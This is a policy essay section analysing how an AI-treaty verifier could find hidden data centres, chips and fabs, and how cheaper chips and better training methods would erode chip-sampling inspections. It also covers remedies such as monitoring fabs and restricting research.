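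Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of Chinese sites. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's newer site and the largest in the world.

Estimating the size of a known site is easier than finding an unknown one. Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres, but its *AI Chip Owners* acknowledges that the database covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power. A serious public effort had therefore yet to match most of the world's AI chips to a building, although most of their owners had little reason to hide them. The database's coverage isn't a detection rate, because the database concentrates on the biggest sites and is still growing.

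A fair test would give analysts images of a whole region without telling them where its data centres were, then compare their list with the true one. It would count false alarms as well as misses. Suppose a country has 10,000 industrial buildings large enough to hold an AI data centre, and 100 of them are AI data centres. If analysts recognise 90% of the data centres and wrongly flag 5% of the other buildings, their list will contain 90 data centres and 495 other buildings. Inspectors would have to visit all 585 sites or use other evidence to narrow the list.

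Such a test would still make the method look better than it is, because today's owners build openly. Scher and Thiergart point out that large training runs happen in a few large data centres while such runs are legal, but that a state breaking a ban would probably hide its run and spread it across many sites.

### Purchases and people

Equipment purchases can narrow the list. A large data centre needs transformers, backup generators, cooling plant and network switches, and a verifier could compare suppliers' sales with the sites a state has declared. A verifier could also compare trade statistics, because the exporting and importing countries both record the same shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference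 would buy about 100,000 H100s.

Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Gaps can also arise because governments classify goods differently or disagree about where a shipment started, so a gap like this is a reason to ask for invoices. It also wouldn't reveal equipment that a state made and used at home.

Inspectors could also compare the number of chips a company bought with the number it has installed. Epoch AI cites an allegation that Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had bought from Nvidia. Megaspeed denies diverting any chips.

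Three of the six layers proposed by Baker and colleagues rely on people, who may notice what instruments miss. Whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and ready to use, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Interviews fail if staff can lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies may be able to work without the inspected state's consent, and their tips led inspectors to most of the known secret nuclear sites, but other countries have trouble checking what they report.

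### Track the chips or look for the sites?

Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips. They give four reasons: training methods increasingly allow many data centres to act as one, secret data centres may be hard to detect, chips are closer to the activity that a treaty would regulate, and chips come from a narrow supply chain that a verifier can monitor. They would still monitor data centres, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

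Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden sites more formally. One of their verification goals is to confirm that nobody has a hidden AI data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. Several of their six layers of evidence would contribute to that goal. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to those layers, so they are hardly more confident than Scher and Thiergart that a verifier could find secret sites from above.

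The disagreement is therefore mostly about emphasis, and the best emphasis depends on whether the hidden chips were made before or after the treaty began. Tracking is clearly better for new chips, because a verifier can count them at the packaging plant before anyone can hide them. If sales records don't lead to the older, untracked chips, a verifier has to find the building that holds them. Site detection therefore matters most in the early years of an agreement.

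How easily a site can be found also depends on its size. The power figures broadly support the view in MIRI's draft treaty that sites with 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find, though their 15 MW of demand stands out only if someone is already checking what industrial sites are for. Under the draft's own cap, the relevant number is 80 chips, which would use about as much power as a small supermarket, too little for any satellite survey to find. Enforcing a strict cap would therefore have to rely on tracking chips and on informants.

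### Training across several sites

In an ordinary large training run, groups of chips hold copies of the same model, work on different data, and combine their updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. For a model with a trillion numbers stored in two bytes each, a full update is 2 terabytes and takes 160 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If the computation for each step took 10 seconds, chips at separate sites would spend 94% of their time waiting.

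Alternatively, the sites could work separately and combine their results less often. If they exchanged updates once every 500 steps, they would work for about 83 minutes and then wait for less than three, losing about 3% of their time. The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the run may need more computing to reach the same quality. How much more is the main uncertainty about this method's overhead, and it probably depends on the number of sites and the size of the model. Each site also needs enough chips to hold a complete copy, so a state can't split such a run across arbitrarily small sites.

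This weakens site detection, because a state no longer needs one building that stands out. In the earlier example, spreading 100,000 chips across twenty sites would put 5,000 chips and about 7.5 MW at each. But the state would have to keep all twenty sites secret. If a verifier had an independent 11% chance of finding each site, it would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. To gain from spreading out, the state would have to make each small site much harder to find than the large one. It might manage this, and the chances would not be fully independent, since a disguise that worked at one site would probably work at the others. Finding one site would also reveal only 5,000 chips, although its staff, suppliers and network connections could lead investigators to more.

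Spreading chips across small sites hinders chip tracking less, because a missing chip is missing from the register whether it sits in a hall with 100,000 others or in a warehouse with 400. But a state could also split a forbidden run among declared sites, and the verifier would then have to check what the chips were doing.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, enough to send answers to users but not training updates. The limit would have to be strict. MIRI's draft allows links of up to 25 gigabits a second before it counts chips as one cluster on bandwidth alone, and at that speed the 2-terabyte update would take about eleven minutes. Sites that exchanged updates every 83 minutes would lose only 11% of their time to the transfers. The draft's separate rule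 on chips networked for one job would still cover such a run, but inspectors would have to discover that the sites were cooperating. A bandwidth limit also works only on chips that the verifier can reach.

### How long could a secret project last?

Suppose N people know about a secret project, and each has a probability p of revealing it in any year, by accident or on purpose. If they act independently, the probability that it stays secret for t years is about e^(−pNt).

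The table's values for N are the counts of named contributors from Baker and colleagues' paper, 287 for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Gemini. The values of p are guesses. The last column assumes the project spends a year preparing its site and then trains for ninety days.

| People who know | Chance that each reveals it in a year | Time by which discovery is as likely as not | Chance of discovery before training ends |
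|---|---|---|---|
| 287 | 0.01% | 24 years | 4% |
| 287 | 0.1% | 2.4 years | 30% |
| 1,254 | 0.01% | 5.5 years | 14% |
| 1,254 | 0.1% | 7 months | 79% |

The results range from near-certain secrecy to probable discovery, mainly because they depend on p, for which there is little evidence. The calculation can also include other sources. For example, if satellites and purchase records together had a 20% chance each year of exposing the project, the 30% in the second row would rise to 47%.

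The most doubtful assumption is that each person's silence is independent of everyone else's. A government would choose people it trusted, tell most of them only part of the plan and punish anyone who talked, so the chance that anyone in the group talks could be far lower than the formula gives. It could also be higher if a single disillusioned manager knew everything. N is also uncertain, because the contributor lists omit electricians, guards and drivers.

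Russia's banned missile offers a rough comparison, since about five years passed before the United States accused Russia of developing it. If secret AI projects also went undetected for five years on average, with a constant risk of discovery, the chance of exposing one during a year of preparation and ninety days of training would be 22%. But this is only one case, and missiles may be easier to detect because testing them requires flying them.

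In this model, most of the chance of discovery comes from the year of preparation. If a state already had the chips and a suitable building, it would need to keep the secret only for the ninety days of training, and the chance in the second row would fall from 30% to 7%.

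## Trend projections: how cheaper and more widespread chip making weakens monitoring

The calculations so far have used today's chips and training methods, but Scher and colleagues think a halt in AI development might have to last for decades. In that time, more firms and countries may learn to make AI chips, which would give inspectors more factories to watch. Chips will probably keep getting faster and cheaper per unit of computing, and developers will probably find ways to reach a given level of AI capability with less computing.

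### The shrinking violation size

Faster chips and better training methods both reduce the violation size M. In Shavit's version of the formula,

M = H / (a × T)

where H is the number of operations that a forbidden run needs, a is the number that one chip does in a day, and T is the number of days available. If H halves and a doubles, M falls to a quarter.

Suppose that H falls threefold every year and a rises 1.4-fold. M then falls 4.2-fold a year, or about 74-fold in three years. A run that took 100,000 chips at the start would by then take about 1,350. In a stock of 10 million chips, inspectors need about 230 random checks for a 90% chance of noticing that 100,000 are missing. They need about 17,000 checks for the same chance of noticing that 1,350 are missing.

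The example understates the inspectors' work because it keeps the stock at 10 million chips. If each year the world's computing power grew 2.5-fold, as assumed earlier, and chips got 1.4 times faster, there would be about 57 million chips after three years, and a single round would take about 97,000 checks. Monthly rounds would take 1.2 million checks a year, about four times what the IAEA's 280 inspectors could do if each made 1,000 checks a year.

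A fixed cap on operations nominally keeps H constant, but it could soon stop limiting capability. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both models are already on the market, and both exceed the limit of 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty. If H kept falling by a factor of three each year, a developer could match either model within eighteen months while staying under the limit.

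### How fast chips improve

The rate for a depends on how performance is measured. Epoch AI found that the raw number of operations a second has risen by about 20% a year. Designers have gained more by adding circuits specialised for AI arithmetic and by using shorter numbers, which a chip can multiply faster. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) gives a trend that works out at about 35% a year, close to the 1.4-fold in the example. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* compares Nvidia's P100 from 2016 with its recent GB300, which has roughly 200 times the performance. That is a steeper rise, of about 1.8-fold a year.

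The GB300 costs only about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after inflation. Across all AI chips, performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. As performance gets cheaper, more actors could afford to cheat. At $31,000 each, the 7,900 H100s that could break a cap of 10^26 operations in a year would cost about $245 million. If H fell threefold a year and prices kept improving at the recent rate, the chips needed to train an equally capable model would cost about $2.7 million three years later. Thousands of companies and some criminal groups could pay that, so a verifier could no longer concentrate on governments and the largest firms.

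### How fast training gets cheaper

Estimates of how fast H falls range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year. The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 statistical study of language models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to sixfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about threefold, by taking the fall in the price of running openly available models and removing the part due to cheaper hardware. Because it measures the cost of using models, it is only weak evidence about the cost of training them.

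At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This range is based on the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level with the least training computation.

This approach can go badly wrong when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Treating that difference as a trend would imply a fivefold gain every month, or 244 million-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against counting such cases, and its own direct comparisons still produced a very wide range. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and finds them all shaky. It gives a best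 guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest rate of progress, about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay the same. This leaves out gains from better data, which may be the largest part of recent progress.

The table repeats the example with these rates. Each row starts from a run that needs 100,000 chips and a stock of 10 million.

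| Rates used | H falls each year | a rises each year | Chips needed after three years | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: Gundlach, raw operations | 1.6-fold | 1.2-fold | 14,100 | 1,600 |
| Illustrative example | 3-fold | 1.4-fold | 1,350 | 17,000 |
| The essay's best guess, Rahman's trend | 10-fold | 1.35-fold | 41 | 570,000 |
| Fast: MIRI's lower figure, P100 to GB300 | 16-fold | 1.8-fold | 4 | 5.5 million |

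The results differ by a factor of more than 3,000, which is too wide a range to predict the year sampling will stop working. In the slow case, inspectors would have little extra work, but in the fast case they would have to examine about 44% of all the chips. (The table's figure is higher because the formula allows inspectors to draw the same chip more than once.) The bottom row can't be taken literally, because four chips don't have enough memory to train a large model efficiently, however few operations it needs. But even in the best-guess row, M falls below the 80 chips that made sampling so laborious under MIRI's cap.

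There are two reasons to think H would fall more slowly under a treaty than these trends imply. The first is that much of the measured progress may depend on training runs getting bigger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about a sixth as much computation as the LSTM in runs of 10^15 operations, and about a twenty-sixth as much in runs thirty times larger. The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If so, developers were getting more out of the same few ideas by using more chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the gains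 would have looked much smaller if training runs had stopped growing, as they would under a treaty. The main weakness of this evidence is that Gundlach's experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates to runs 100,000 times larger.

The other reason is that copying a capability takes less computation than reaching it first. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training computation. But distillation requires the larger model to exist already, and according to Epoch AI's essay, it does not by itself take a developer past that model. H may therefore fall quickly for capabilities that somebody already has, and more slowly for those that a treaty has kept everyone from reaching. For this reason, a treaty would be easier to maintain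 if it were signed before anyone trained a dangerous model.

### Who can make the chips

Chip making is still very concentrated. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen facilities that could use a 14-nanometre or finer process, which efficient AI chips require. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, found that a small number of fabs still make virtually all high-end AI chips. The lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and packaging come from the few companies described earlier. Barnett concludes that tracking new chips will be considerably easier than finding those already sold.

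China is the main exception, because SMIC makes Huawei's processors there. Huawei produced an estimated 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Manufacturers worldwide sold about 12 million that year, if the cumulative total grew 2.5-fold to reach 20 million. Huawei's share was therefore only around 4%, but its output was still 67 times the M of 7,900. China would have to accept inspectors at its own fabs, because foreign sales records would contain little about these chips.

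The number of relevant fabs also depends on H. When a forbidden run takes tens of thousands of the best chips, a fab that can make only old designs is no threat. But if a run took only 41 GB300s, about 8,200 chips as slow as the P100, which dates from 2016, could do the same arithmetic. They would use far more electricity and spend more time exchanging data, but a government might accept that. Better training methods could therefore bring older fabs within the scope of a treaty even if nobody built a new one.

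Barnett also considers whether chips could be made in a new way that would not need enormous factories. He thinks this is unlikely in the near term because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

### What a secret fab would need

A secret fab could be small. If 48 of the 60 chips on each wafer worked, as in the earlier packaging example, 7,900 H100-sized chips would take only about 165 wafers. A commercial fab processes tens of thousands a month. Even if only one chip in ten worked, which would ruin a company, a government could get 7,900 chips from about 1,300 wafers.

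The high cost of chip making keeps the number of producers down, but the difficulty of obtaining the machines, and of finding people who can make them work together, is probably a better safeguard. A new leading-edge fab costs $20 billion or more, and most companies have given up competing because each generation has been more expensive than the last. But those prices are for factories that must produce huge volumes at a profit. A small line would be much cheaper. It would still be expensive, because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps and even a small line needs most of the same kinds of machine.

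Some of these needs would be easier for a verifier to notice than others.

- **Lithography machines.** Very few companies make the advanced ones, and they know where they delivered them. The machines are also huge and need regular servicing and spare parts. A verifier should track older models as well as extreme-ultraviolet ones, because SMIC has made advanced chips with older machines by exposing each layer several times.
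- **High-bandwidth memory.** An H100 uses five stacks, so 7,900 would need about 40,000. The few companies that make this memory could report any large order from a buyer with no declared AI chips to put it in.
- **Experienced engineers.** The people who can run an advanced process are scarce, and colleagues might notice if several left for jobs they would not discuss.
- **Electricity, pure water, gases and chemicals.** A fab needs plenty of each, but so do the many factories that make chips for cars and phones. These records would help to confirm a suspicion more than to raise one.

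Lithography and memory are the best of these clues while a state has to import them, but they would be much less useful in a country that made its own. Shavit's chip directory depends on other countries being able to detect each new fab, for instance by watching the trade in lithography equipment. That will be harder if China builds a complete supply chain at home.

### Consumer chips and AI-designed chips

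Most monitoring proposals leave out ordinary gaming cards because they are poor at large-scale training, mainly due to the slow links between them. Shavit puts the link speed at 900 gigabytes a second for an H100 and 64 for Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card. Researchers have trained models over slow links, but doing so takes substantially more time and money.

The gap is narrower if we count only arithmetic. By the export-control measure, an RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's performance, so about 24,000 of them equal 7,900 H100s. If the illustrative rates continued and applied to gaming cards too, then after about seven years of progress, one card could do the necessary operations in a year. That progress would take fifteen years at the slow rates in the table and about four at the essay's best guess. Memory would probably become the limit before then. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, and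 just storing a model with a trillion two-byte numbers takes more than eighty cards, so models would also have to shrink a great deal.

Barnett thinks monitoring chips would probably become infeasible if a single consumer card could train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and consider such monitoring morally undesirable. Shavit suggests that a verifier could instead look for buildings full of gaming cards, or regulate the high-capacity network switches needed to connect them. Both measures would work against someone assembling thousands of cards, but not against someone who has only three.

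Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. The largest open models, at about a terabyte according to Barnett, are too big for consumer hardware but fit in the memory of thirteen H100s. MIRI's draft treaty exempts groups of up to 16 H100s. If someone trained a dangerous model and it leaked, a verifier would have to control groups of chips small enough that the draft lets anyone own them. This is why Barnett puts so much weight on preventing the training.

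AI might also speed up chip making. Google has used machine learning to arrange the components on its TPUs, though outside researchers have disputed how much this helped. Better design software would raise a and could help newcomers design competitive chips. They would still need a fab, so this alone would not defeat a verifier who watches production. AI that helped engineers get more working chips out of older machines would be a bigger problem, because it would make advanced manufacturing possible in more places. Any estimate of how soon that might happen is a guess.

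### Large stocks and ageing chips

Monitoring the largest training runs may become easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year. If the world's stock of computing power grows only 2.5-fold a year, the share used by each of these runs doubles annually, and the number of random checks needed to catch one halves. Shavit argued similarly in 2023 that runs near the frontier would remain detectable with few samples for the foreseeable future. Somebody with a few thousand hidden chips could reproduce an older model, but companies with millions would be well ahead by then.

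This trend helps if the danger comes from whichever model is the most capable. It helps little if a certain capability is dangerous no matter how many others have it, and a treaty that halts training would also stop the frontier from pulling further ahead. The trend can't last in any case, because a training run that grows faster than the total stock of chips would eventually need every chip in the world.

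Wear reduces the threat from unregistered chips only if they fail faster than H falls. Suppose a state has hidden 2,000 H100s, about a quarter of the 7,900 it would need, and 25% of them fail each year. If H falls threefold a year, the remaining chips will be enough in about twenty months. If H falls 1.6-fold a year, that will take seven and a half years. The 25% failure rate is a pessimistic assumption for the owner, since technicians at the American supercomputing centre replaced only about 0.45% of their chips a year. At that rate, the wait would be about fifteen months if H falls threefold a year and three years if it falls 1.6-fold.

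So ageing only delays the problem, unless progress in training methods nearly stops. A first inventory that missed 2,000 chips might look good enough at first but be inadequate two years later.

### Lower thresholds

The obvious response to a falling M is to lower the treaty's thresholds too. Baker recommends updating any limit on computation as methods improve, and Scher and colleagues accept that the size threshold for monitoring clusters would have to fall threefold a year to give the same assurance.

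How long a treaty can keep lowering its monitoring threshold depends on where the threshold starts. A treaty that first monitored clusters of 1,000 H100s would have to cover groups of 16 within four years. One that began at 16, as MIRI's draft does, would reach single chips in about two and a half years. Each reduction also brings in owners who are less able to cope with inspections, first universities and small companies, and eventually people at home. Lowering the threshold could therefore keep a loose treaty working for several more years, but it would extend a strict one very little.

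### Monitored fabs and fewer data centres

Inspecting fabs limits how many new chips can go missing, though it doesn't slow the fall in M. Because there are so few fabs to inspect, it probably gives more protection for its cost than any other remedy. To keep the number of fabs small, Barnett would allow exports of chip-making machines only to countries likely to accept inspections later. But these restrictions give the excluded countries a strong reason to develop their own machines. The restrictions may delay the spread of chip making for years and then leave the verifier with a supplier it can't monitor.

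Barnett would also limit direct sales to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies. Inspectors would have fewer buildings to visit, and small users could still do their work. But those users would lose some privacy and depend on a few firms, most of them American. Countries that want their own AI infrastructure would object.

Very large sites create a different risk, because concentrating chips protects well against secret cheating but poorly against a state that openly leaves the treaty. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If all of Colossus 2 could work efficiently on one run, it would reach 10^26 operations in about two days. Inspectors would have almost no time to respond if the government expelled them, even though they knew where the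 chips were. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if everyone dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, but they chose to keep both so that people could go on using existing AI.

### Limits on research

Only limits on research would slow the fall in M itself. The table shows how long M would take to drop from 7,900 chips to 80, the level at which sampling becomes very laborious. It assumes, for illustration, that a ban on research into training methods would slow progress from threefold to 1.6-fold a year and that a limit on chip research would stop chips from getting faster.

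| Restriction | H falls each year | a rises each year | Time for M to fall from 7,900 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.2 years |
| Chip research only | 3-fold | None | 4.2 years |
| Training methods only | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold | 5.7 years |
| Both | 1.6-fold | None | 9.8 years |

Freezing chip performance doesn't seem worthwhile, because it would gain about a year while depriving science, medicine and other users of fast processors of better chips. Restricting research on training methods would gain more time and do less harm to other fields, although it would be harder to enforce. Baker's nuclear precedents are of limited help here, because inspectors can't count ideas as they can physical material.

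Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no way to do without it. They worry about sudden advances as much as steady ones. The 2024 study behind the threefold figure estimated that the transformer alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Another invention like it could suddenly make a treaty's thresholds out of date. Their draft treaty would ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification, but allow work on specific uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check whether developers had used methods outside an approved list in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows.

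Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, so a government that recruited many of the best for a secret programme might attract attention. But Barnett notes that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may be no more willing to open classified research programmes to inspection than military data centres. He considers the spread of hardware difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress almost impossible. Governments can buy back or seize chips, but a better training method remains available to everyone once it is public.

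A ban on human research would also do much less if AI systems could do the research themselves, because they could improve training methods while running on chips that the treaty permits for ordinary use. Epoch AI's essay suggests that a shortage of computing power would probably hold them back, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. A training run that needed 100,000 chips at the start of that year would need only one at the end.
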